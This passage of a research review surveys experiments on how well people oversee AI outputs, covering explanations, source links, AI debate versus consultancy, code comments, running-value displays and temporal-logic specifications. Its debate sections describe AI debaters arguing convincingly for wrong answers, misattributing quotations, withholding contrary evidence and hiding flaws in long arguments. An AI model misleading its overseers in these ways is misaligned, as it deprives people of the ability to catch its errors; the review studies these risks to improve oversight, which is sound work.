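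People who read the passages scored about as well as the two-sided group when the AI was wrong and somewhat better when it was right, but neither difference was statistically significant. They took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for people who read the one-sided explanation. People who got both the passages and the one-sided explanation were no faster than those who got the passages alone. They were also less accurate on claims the AI got wrong (43 percent compared with 54 percent), though with only 16 people per group, that difference could be due to chance.

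### Arguments about several options

For decisions with more than two possible answers, some researchers propose "evaluative AI", which gives arguments for and against several options instead of recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested it with 450 people living in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants had to choose which provision of German law a post broke. For example, a post that calls foreigners parasites and demands that people drive them out falls under incitement to hatred.

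A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one highlighted provision with a short rationale. The rest used "evaluative AI", which let them read arguments for and against the various provisions but didn't select one. Everyone with AI help judged two illegal posts, one with correct advice and one with an error planted by the researchers. When the advice was correct, 86.7 percent of people with the single recommendation chose the right provision, compared with 82.0 percent of people with evaluative AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, 46.0 percent of people with the single recommendation chose the right provision, compared with 74.0 percent of people with evaluative AI.

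This is the best evidence that setting out both sides can help, because people's accuracy rose far more when the AI was wrong than it fell when the AI was right. If both differences are real, evaluative AI would lead to more correct choices overall as long as the AI's advice was right less than about 86 percent of the time.

The advantage was greatest when the wrong provision was legally close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. It was much smaller for irrelevant provisions, such as a privacy law about photographs. People were better at rejecting these provisions with either kind of help.

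However, the single recommendation presented the error more strongly than Evaluative AI did. It highlighted the wrong provision, while Evaluative AI only gave that provision stronger support than the others, many of which had weak arguments or placeholder text. People may have done better with Evaluative AI because nothing was highlighted, not because they weighed the arguments. Researchers could test this by showing people the same list of arguments with one provision highlighted.

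People also took longer with evaluative AI, spending a median of 236 seconds on a post with correct advice, compared with 204 seconds with the single recommendation. Evaluative AI did not improve the reasons they wrote for their reports either. Two trained raters scored these reasons on criteria including coverage of the legal requirements and depth of reasoning, and found no reliable difference between any of the groups. An overseer who has to justify a decision to someone else may therefore need a different kind of help.

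### More persuasive one-sided explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that explanations in a neutral tone cause less overreliance than persuasive ones. In the study, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 to 75 percent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

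Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI's predictions more often when they had an explanation. This increase was statistically significant for the neutral style, marginal for the persuasive style, and tapered off for the extreme style, whose exaggerated language may have put people off.

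Following a mostly correct AI more often did not raise accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. In the two groups given persuasive explanations, 22.5 and 23.8 percent of people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30.0 percent of people given no explanations and 31.2 percent of those given neutral ones, but chance could explain these differences.

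GPT-4o wrote its explanations from the same facts that participants could see in the table, so the text could interpret the evidence but not add to it. The extra reliance on wrong predictions appeared even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

### Links and contradictions

Readers who can't solve a problem can sometimes still check an explanation against sources or look for contradictions within it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

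| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values, again calculated from the agreement rates, are negative without links because people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

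Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But when a wrong answer had links, adding an explanation raised agreement from 68.2 to 76.9 percent, undoing most of the reduction from the links.

People opened a link in 22 to 28 percent of the cases where they had one, and least often when a wrong answer also came with an explanation. Even so, 45 participants wrote that they gave a different answer from Theta's because the sources contradicted it. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Links to pages that repeat the AI's mistake could also raise confidence, without helping readers catch the mistake.

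Contradictions within an explanation can also reveal an error. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. However, the contradictions occurred naturally, in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

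Si and colleagues found the same cue in people's comments. When people who saw only the one-sided explanation correctly rejected its verdict, they mentioned that the explanation contradicted itself in 40.7 percent of their reasons. In one explanation, for example, the evidence that Neptune does not have more than 13 moons was that it has 14. People who also had the Wikipedia passages relied mostly on those, and mentioned contradictions in only 15.9 percent of cases.

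A reader needs no special knowledge to see that 14 is more than 13. Kim and colleagues caution that contradictions may make little difference in long or technical explanations, where readers might not notice them. Looking for contradictions also doesn't help readers catch a wrong answer whose explanation is consistent, and nine of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers were consistent.

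## Debates between AIs judged by people

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments. A person who knows less than they do then decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check themselves. The researchers assumed that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

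Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a person questions a single AI that argues for one answer. The experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training AI systems on human ratings, where a system may learn to sound truthful to people who can't tell whether it is.

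In most experiments, people have judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Much of that advantage may come from hearing both sides and having quotations they can trust, and less of it from the debaters' replies to each other.

### A debate about a hike

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued about science-fiction stories that the human judges could not read. When a debater quoted the story, a program marked the quotation as verified if it exactly matched the text. The judges had to rely on the debaters for everything else about the story.

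One question was what part a girl called Teena plays in the first two chapters. Debater A had the right answer, that she joins her neighbour Eddie on a hike to look for uranium, and they find none but have lunch together. Debater B had to argue that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on the hike.

In the first round, A quoted lines about searching all morning and eating sandwiches. B quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. Someone who heard only B would have seen a relevant quotation and had no obvious reason to doubt B. In the second round, A replied that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B quoted more of the explanation but nothing that placed it on the hike, and in the last round argued that the timing didn't matter. The judge chose A with 85 percent confidence.

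The program checks only that the quoted words appear in the story, not who says them or when. In a debate about why a man called Paul was in Tangier, the debater with the wrong answer quoted another character describing his own job and attributed the words to Paul. The opponent objected but never quoted enough of the conversation to show who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55 percent confidence and gave the highlighted quotation as a reason for trusting that debater.

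### Four early experiments

The first tests used human writers in place of AI debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw excerpts the writers had picked to support each answer, and some saw the story, the excerpts and an argument for each answer.

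Depending on the type of question, workers scored 63 to 70 percent with the story alone, 72 to 74 percent with excerpts, and 68 to 72 percent with excerpts and arguments. The excerpts helped, but adding arguments did not. Workers were also about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each additional excerpt supporting it.

The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, allowed them five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain. With only a weak incentive to abstain, judges were right 72.2 percent of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8 percent with excerpts alone. With a stronger incentive, the figures were 64.7 and 66.7 percent,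 mostly because judges abstained more. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judges. Their 19 participants, mostly experienced competitive debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The evidence is somewhat weaker than that p-value suggests, because the same few people made many of the judgements.

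Khan and colleagues found a gap of the same size between debate and consultancy with AI debaters. Their 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60 percent on a separate set of questions.

| | Parrish, one turn | Parrish, two turns | Michael | Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
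| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Turns per debater | 1 | 2 | Judge decided (average 2.7) | 3 |
| Length limit | 500 characters | 500 characters for the first argument | 750 characters per turn | 150 words per turn |
| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes | In one version |
| Compared with | Excerpts without arguments | Excerpts without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no help |
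| Benefit from debate | None found | None found | 10 points | 10 points |

### Which differences matter

All four experiments gave judges genuine quotations, so quotations alone can't explain why only the later two found a benefit. Differences in rebuttals, judge questions and argument length are also unlikely explanations, based on separate tests with people. Parrish and colleagues found no significant change when judges moved from the first arguments to the rebuttals. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether or not judges could ask questions. In a preliminary experiment, they also compared arguments of about 100 words with ones of more than 300. Length probably had little effect, because judges were 86 to 92 percent accurate on debates without judge questions in all their experiments with GPT-4 models.

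Turns may still matter when a judge decides too soon. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had decided after one round, before either side could rebut the other.

The more likely explanation is that the experiments tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the relevant excerpts and can look at the story. The later experiments tested whether two speakers are better than one for someone who has no other information. None of the experiments tested whether people would do as well with the debaters' quotations alone. Khan and colleagues tried this only with AI judges, which were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. People may be similar, since 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on the quotations.

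Hearing both sides is also an advantage in itself. A consultancy judge has to decide whether to believe one speaker, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two is more believable. For a choice between two options, signal detection theory predicts:

accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ is the inverse of the function z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies between people, judges accepted 40 percent of the wrong answers and, based on the overall accuracy, about 88 percent of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.43. The formula predicts that the same judges would have been right 84 percent of the time if they had heard one consultant for each answer. This matches the accuracy in debates. For Khan and colleagues' experiment, the formula predicts at least 86 percent, close to the actual accuracy of 88 percent.

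These estimates suggest that the rebuttals added little. But each debater had only half as many words per turn as a consultant, so the rebuttals may have made up for their shorter arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges showed a similar pattern on hard questions. They scored 56.7 percent with one consultant, 62.0 percent with one consultant for each side and 65.7 percent with debate.

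The advantage of debate also depends on how convincingly the speakers argue for wrong answers. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human speakers with GPT-4, judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right one.

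Skilled consultants are more likely to mislead judges because they can leave out evidence against their answer. Judges failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant in 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and in 74 percent of those in Khan and colleagues'. When judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had overlooked good evidence. Better debaters should make that mistake less often, though they would also be better at defending wrong answers.

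### Debates without a text to check

More recent experiments have used factual claims about the world instead of stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate (70.1 percent) than with consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among the 80 who questioned a consultant.

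The debate group started 10 points lower, so some of its gain may be due to a low starting score that happened by chance. A better estimate includes two other groups, who also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, a smaller gain but very unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then abandoned | Final accuracy |
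|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (324 people) | 35% | 16% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41% | 44% | 48.8% |

Debate moved people towards the truth more often than away from it, while consultants were about equally persuasive in both directions. But the consultancy group is so small that the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

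Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Similarly, after groups of judges discussed a debate they had read, their confidence rose by 5 points but their accuracy stayed at about 62 percent.

People who read Carro and colleagues' debates were still wrong about 41 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that Carro and colleagues' debaters had no source text to quote. In a debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flights, one debater pointed out that Concorde was already in service in 1976, while the other maintained that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could only weigh one assertion against the other. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified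 evidence, a debater can invent a story in which its answer is correct.

Another recent study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), casts doubt on the assumption that lying is harder than telling the truth. A single AI tried to persuade people of true or false claims. When people were unsure of the answer, it was as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. False claims did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth, and they least need help overseeing an AI. A debate could still work under these conditions, but the opponent would have to expose the lie, because the judge would not notice it unaided.

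### Showing evidence without a verdict

If much of the benefit of a debate comes from its quotations, an AI might help most by finding evidence without arguing from it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested something close to this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with people who checked facts in AI outputs. An AI assistant made these people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only the search results and evidence.

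*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an earlier paper from the company, warned that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The fact-checking study did not compare evidence with a debate. It also removed the explanation, confidence and verdict together, so it can't show which of them caused the overreliance.

### Flaws that nobody can find

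The most serious objection to debate is that a long argument can hide a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose an AI defends a false claim about a bridge's strength with a 1,000-step calculation that contains one wrong step. The opponent has good reason to doubt the result but doesn't know which step is wrong. If the judge has time to check only one step and picks it at random, the chance of finding the error is one in a thousand.

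The judge can't reject every long argument that an opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a correct calculation. But if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can identify the flaw, the false claim would win.

The experiments with people barely test this objection. Both debaters could read the whole story, which was short enough to search for the decisive passage, and a single quotation could often settle the dispute. High accuracy under those conditions is weak evidence of how accurately people would judge debates about a large program or a long scientific argument.

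One proposed reply is prover-estimator debate, in which one AI breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second AI can therefore express doubt without naming the faulty step. The first AI can dispute an estimate, and the process then repeats on that smaller claim. Carro and colleagues describe this as theoretical work, so it still needs testing with human judges.

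Another reply is to have the AIs cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that they reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. This should help when the AIs can identify where they disagree. It is less promising for the bridge calculation, where the opponent rejects the conclusion but has no particular step to dispute.

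Michael and colleagues hoped that judges would remain unsure when an argument was too complex to follow, so that a debate would end in a stalemate instead of a confident mistake. Their judges were not that well calibrated, and were right only 88 percent of the time when they were at least 95 percent confident about a debate between people.

A protocol that narrows a dispute to one checkable step still depends on a person checking that step correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore accounts in its guarantees for both how often a person carries out a check incorrectly and how often the check itself would pass a false claim. Judges often made such mistakes in the debate experiments. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38 percent of the debates they got wrong.

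## Code, comments and running values

A reader who checks an argument in prose has to carry out every step, but if the reasoning is written as a program, a computer can carry out the steps and the reader can look at the results. The pseudo-code in Zhou and colleagues' experiment lacked this advantage because it only displayed arithmetic and did not have to run.

People can check AI-written code by reading the code itself, reading a plain-language account of it (such as a comment or summary), or looking at the values it produces as it runs. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026), a study of people who built data visualisations with AI tools, participants rarely read the source code. Displays of running values have given the most promising results so far, while comments have done little to help programmers catch errors and have sometimes hidden them.

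### The most common pair of letters

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues gave programmers a task that shows how the three formats differ. A program must find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and, if several pairs are tied, return the one that comes first in the alphabet.

Take the string "tgtgagag". The pairs tg, ga and ag each appear twice and gt appears once, so the right answer is ag. An AI model might write this:

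```
def most_common_pair(text):
    # Return the most common pair, resolving ties alphabetically
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

The loop counts the pairs correctly. The last line picks the pair with the highest count, but when pairs tie, Python keeps the first one it reaches, so the program returns tg.

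The comment describes the task perfectly, so someone who reads only the comment will find nothing wrong. Someone who reads the code will catch the error only if they wonder what the last line does with a tie. Running the program gives tg, which looks plausible to anyone who hasn't counted the pairs. A display of running values shows more:

```
counts   tg: 2   gt: 1   ga: 2   ag: 2
return   tg
```

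The tie is now visible, and the reader only has to remember the rule about the alphabet.

### Seventeen programmers

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested such a display with 17 people, most of them students. Eight used live programming, in which the editor shows the values at each line and updates them after every edit. The other nine had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see the values in between. For each task, everyone chose from five AI suggestions. None was correct for the letter-pair task, and two were correct for the other task, which used the data-analysis library Pandas to calculate statistics about dogs.

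The researchers counted six failures to judge the suggestions properly, all in the group without live values. Only three of these were missed errors, in which people accepted a letter-pair program that ignored the rule about ties. In the other three, people ran out of time on the Pandas task before they finished checking.

On each task, three of nine people failed in one group and none of eight in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine failed at least one, compared with none of the eight (p of about 0.03). That second comparison combines two different kinds of failure and was not part of the study's analysis, so it is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people rather than firm evidence.

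How people found the tie suggests that the display helped. Five of the eight people with live values noticed the equal counts on the screen. Without live values, five people also found the problem, but only one by looking at intermediate values. Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code, and the other two ran only one suggestion. One of those two said that reading the comments was a key reason for their choice. The suggestion they chose began with a comment that wrongly described it as resolving ties alphabetically.

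Live values also reduced the time people spent reading suggestions. On the Pandas task, people with the display spent a median of 14 percent of their time in the suggestions panel, compared with 30 percent for people without it (p = 0.02), and they found the task less demanding. The difference was smaller on the letter-pair task (25 and 37 percent) and could be due to chance. Participants said that reading code didn't help much when it called unfamiliar library functions.

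### What comments add

A comment may describe what the code does or only what someone wanted it to do, and the reader has to check the code to know which. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of comments with 86 Python programmers. They judged AI-written assertions, which are short checks of whether a function's output is right. Some assertions had no comment, some had an exact one, and others had a comment that left something out, added something or did both.

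The programmers recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but caught only 49.0 percent of the wrong ones. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, with a bias towards accepting assertions. The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those with more experience did not do detectably better.

Even exact comments did not detectably improve accuracy, and people took about 20 seconds longer with them. Accuracy was 54.3 percent with incomplete comments, compared with 62.7 percent with no comments. That difference could be due to chance, but people were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Incomplete comments also made people more confident than no comments did.

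In a follow-up study, ten programmers described their thinking aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that would break it. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and used the example to confirm it. A display of running values may help because it shows people an example before they suspect an error.

Explanations can also raise trust without raising agreement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people read AI reviews of proposed code changes. They put the most trust in reviews with the most detailed explanations, but they agreed most often with reviews that gave feedback without a detailed explanation, at 89 percent of the time. Neither trust nor agreement measures how many of the AI's mistakes they caught.

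Translating code into plain language by fixed rules can prevent misleading comments, because the description can't include a step that the code lacks. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, built a system that does this for most code. Such a description of the letter-pair program would not mention the alphabet, because the code never uses it.

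Two programmers examined 394 bugs in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and judged that 325 (82 percent) were visible in these descriptions. Most of the rest involved details of Python, such as how a library function behaves. Because the programmers also had the tests and error messages, the 82 percent is closer to an upper limit than to the share of bugs a reader would actually catch. Yuan and colleagues later tested the system with eight users, but measured whether the final code worked, not how many errors people noticed.

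### People who never see the code

Plain-language accounts matter most to people who can't read code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI analyses of sales data. Participants saw only a description of the method and the results. The researchers made sure each description matched the code, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered bonuses to the best performers.

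People still missed many serious flaws. In one analysis, the AI looked for the settings that would maximise sales but considered only values the company had already tried. None of the ten people in the first survey objected, although noticing the problem takes no technical knowledge. People were better at spotting faulty logic than at noticing that something was missing.

A second survey with 18 people tested two other layouts. One divided the description into marked steps, and the other also listed two alternatives for each step. The steps substantially changed how often people noticed only one of the flaws. The AI had to find the effect of the best price between 800 and 1,200 dollars, but tested only 1,000 dollars. Five of ten people noticed this in ordinary paragraphs, eight of nine with marked steps, and four of nine with steps and alternatives. With so few people, all these differences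 could be due to chance. The alternatives were often too technical for participants to assess, though people who saw them found more flaws in four of the other analyses.

*UserTrace* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from describing software in terms of what its users need. The system infers these needs from the code and links them to it. People using it were 85 percent accurate at judging whether AI-written projects matched their intentions, compared with 63 percent without it, and they took about a third less time. These accuracy figures don't show whether people caught more faulty projects or wrongly rejected fewer good ones.

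### Programs that already pass their tests

*Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested running values on errors that ordinary tests had missed. A machine-learning tool had proposed many fixes for each of four real bugs, and every fix passed all the tests. The 28 participants had 20 minutes to find the fix that really worked.

In one bug, a statistical function multiplied 1,500 × 1,500 × 3,001. The result is about 6.75 billion, but the program used a type of number that can't exceed about 2.1 billion, so the stored value was negative. The function then failed when it tried to take the square root of that value. The right fix was to use a type that can hold larger numbers. Another proposed fix replaced 1,500 × 1,500 with 1,500 × 2 × 2. This makes no sense, but it passed because the test checked only that the final result was above 0.1.

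Each participant worked on three of the bugs, each with a different kind of help:

| Help with choosing a fix | Found the right fix | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Table of running values for several fixes | 28 of 28 | 7.5 minutes |
| Questions that filter out fixes | 26 of 28 | 11.1 minutes |
| List of fixes only | 20 of 28 | 11.8 minutes |

All eight people who failed with the plain list succeeded with the table, a result unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008). The table's main advantage over the filtering questions was speed. However, the tool with the table also grouped similar fixes and started with a short selection, so the running values may not explain all of the improvement. In separate questions, 22 participants agreed that the values had helped them and 20 agreed that the short selection had.

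AI agents that carry out programming tasks in many steps produce long records of what they did. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared text logs of such runs with an interactive diagram. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten runs, five in each format. They were right 95 percent of the time with the diagram and 76 percent with the logs, and took an average of 44 seconds per question with the diagram and 100 with the logs. Some questions were about where or why an error had occurred and others only about what the agent had done, so these averages do not show how much the diagram helped people find errors.

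The diagram marks failed steps in red, such as a command that the computer rejected, but it doesn't mark a step that runs normally and gives the wrong result, like the program that returns tg.

### Database queries and highlighted code

Parts of a database query can also be run separately. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) describes a participant who switched off part of an AI-written query to test the inner part alone. But there is little evidence on how many errors people catch this way. In Sullivan, Cao and colleagues' *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), 16 people debugged queries with and without AI. They trusted the AI but varied widely in how much work they gave it. The study was qualitative, so it can't show which approach exposes more errors.

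In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, splitting queries into described blocks helped students catch more errors. Diagrams may help too, though the evidence for them is less direct. *QueryVis* (2020) found that people understood queries faster from logic diagrams than from the code. They also made 21 percent fewer errors with the diagrams, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Highlighting doubtful code could direct attention to the right line, depending on how the highlights are chosen. A model can assign a low probability to a harmless variable name and a high probability to a line that mishandles ties. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested two kinds of highlights with 30 programmers. One marked the code to which the model had given the lowest probability, and the other marked the code that a separate model predicted programmers were most likely to edit.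 Programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits with the second kind. *HiLDe* (2025) cites a finding that highlighting a model's uncertainty has no benefit by itself, and adds alternatives and explanations to its highlights.

### What running the code can't reveal

Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs someone tried. Given "agagtgtg", the faulty letter-pair program correctly returns ag, because ag is the first of the tied pairs both in the string and alphabetically. Given "tgtga", it correctly returns tg, and even a display of running values doesn't expose the fault, because there is no tie.

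One of Kaufman and colleagues' assertions has the same weakness. It checks a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats, but it doesn't remove repeats from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], while the assertion requires [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the people who saw this assertion caught the error. Running it on the two examples in the function's description would not have revealed the error, because the first list has no repeats in either example.

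Many people test less than that. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, 52.8 percent described checking AI-written code by running it to see whether it produced an error. Only 22.5 percent mentioned inspecting the output, 7.5 percent comparing it with a known result, and 2.8 percent using a set of tests. The letter-pair program would pass the first of these checks, because it runs without an error message.

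People also can't learn what a program should do by running it. In Yuan and colleagues' study, between 44 and 47 percent of the bugs visible in the descriptions arose because the instructions had left something unspecified. For example, a model might write code that silently returns a substitute value where the user wanted an error message. The code then works as designed, and only the user can decide whether that is acceptable.

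Well-chosen tests can raise such questions. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists without mentioning repeats. The system proposes tests on which its candidate programs disagree, and the user rejects one of these tests, making clear that each element should appear only once.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested this approach by asking 15 people to find the one correct program among five. The correct program came from the benchmark that supplied the tasks, and an AI had written the other four. People succeeded 40 percent of the time without tests and 84 percent of the time when they first judged whether two proposed tests should pass. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than having no tests. Part of the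 benefit came from having fewer programs to check, because the system removed those that conflicted with people's answers, usually leaving three or four.

The same mechanism can turn a misunderstanding into an error, because the system discards the correct program when a person supplies the wrong output. Participants could ask the researchers to clarify the task, so misunderstandings may be more common among overseers who have nobody to ask.

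## Formal logic and machine-checked proofs

A formal specification can cover every possible case, unlike a test run, and software can check whether a system or a proof meets it. People still have to decide whether the specification matches what they wanted. In experiments, they have done this poorly whether the specification was presented in symbols, in English or as a diagram.

### Rules for capture the flag

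In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for a robot playing a simple grid version of capture the flag, and asked whether every plan that followed a given rule would win. To win, the robot had to reach the flag and bring it home while staying clear of any red players, who did not move.

The rules used signal temporal logic, a notation for how a system must behave over time. Its two basic operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"), each with a time window. G[0,30] means that a condition holds at every step from 0 to 30, and F[0,30] means that it holds at one or more of those steps.

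Suppose a rule requires the robot to keep its distance from red and reach the flag. As a formula, with ∧ for "and", it might look like this:

```
G[0,30](distance_to_red > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at_flag)
```

The same rule in indented English:

```
Both of these are true:
    At every step from 0 to 30:
        the robot is more than 1 square from red
    At some step from 0 to 30:
        the robot is at the flag
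```

And as a decision tree:

```
More than 1 square from red at every step from 0 to 30?
  no  --> breaks the rule
  yes --> At the flag at some step from 0 to 30?
            no  --> breaks the rule
            yes --> follows the rule
```

All three versions leave out bringing the flag home. A robot that walks to the flag and waits there follows the rule but still loses. To fix this, the rule has to put one "eventually" inside the other, so that the robot is at the flag at some step and at home at a later step. Just adding "and eventually at home" would not work if the robot starts at home, because that condition is already true at step 0.

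Each participant judged 30 rules, choosing among three answers: the rule guarantees a win, no plan can follow it, or some plans that follow it lose. They were right 45 percent of the time. Random guessing would have given 33 percent, but half the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always chose that answer could have expected 50 percent.

The format had no significant effect on accuracy. If participants saw the three formats about equally often, each format received around 620 judgements, enough to detect an 8-point difference most of the time. A large benefit from English or trees is therefore unlikely. The English version spelled out every symbol, but the reader still had to imagine all the plans the rule allowed and look for one that loses. Larkin and Simon would call most of this work inference, where they expected format to matter least.

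People also tended to approve the rules. They were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. In the example above, they would picture the robot fetching the flag and carrying it home, see that the rule permits this, and approve the rule.

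People who knew more about formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, scored somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Participants tended to prefer the English version, although it had not made them more accurate.

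The participants were new to the task and had done a few practice questions, so a trained overseer might do better. But the rules had only 17 to 49 symbols, and rules for a real robot would be longer. The results matter partly because researchers had often assumed the opposite. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable to people. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

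### Drawing examples

Having people produce plans themselves is one way to make them consider more. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which the robot only had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near red. Participants chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

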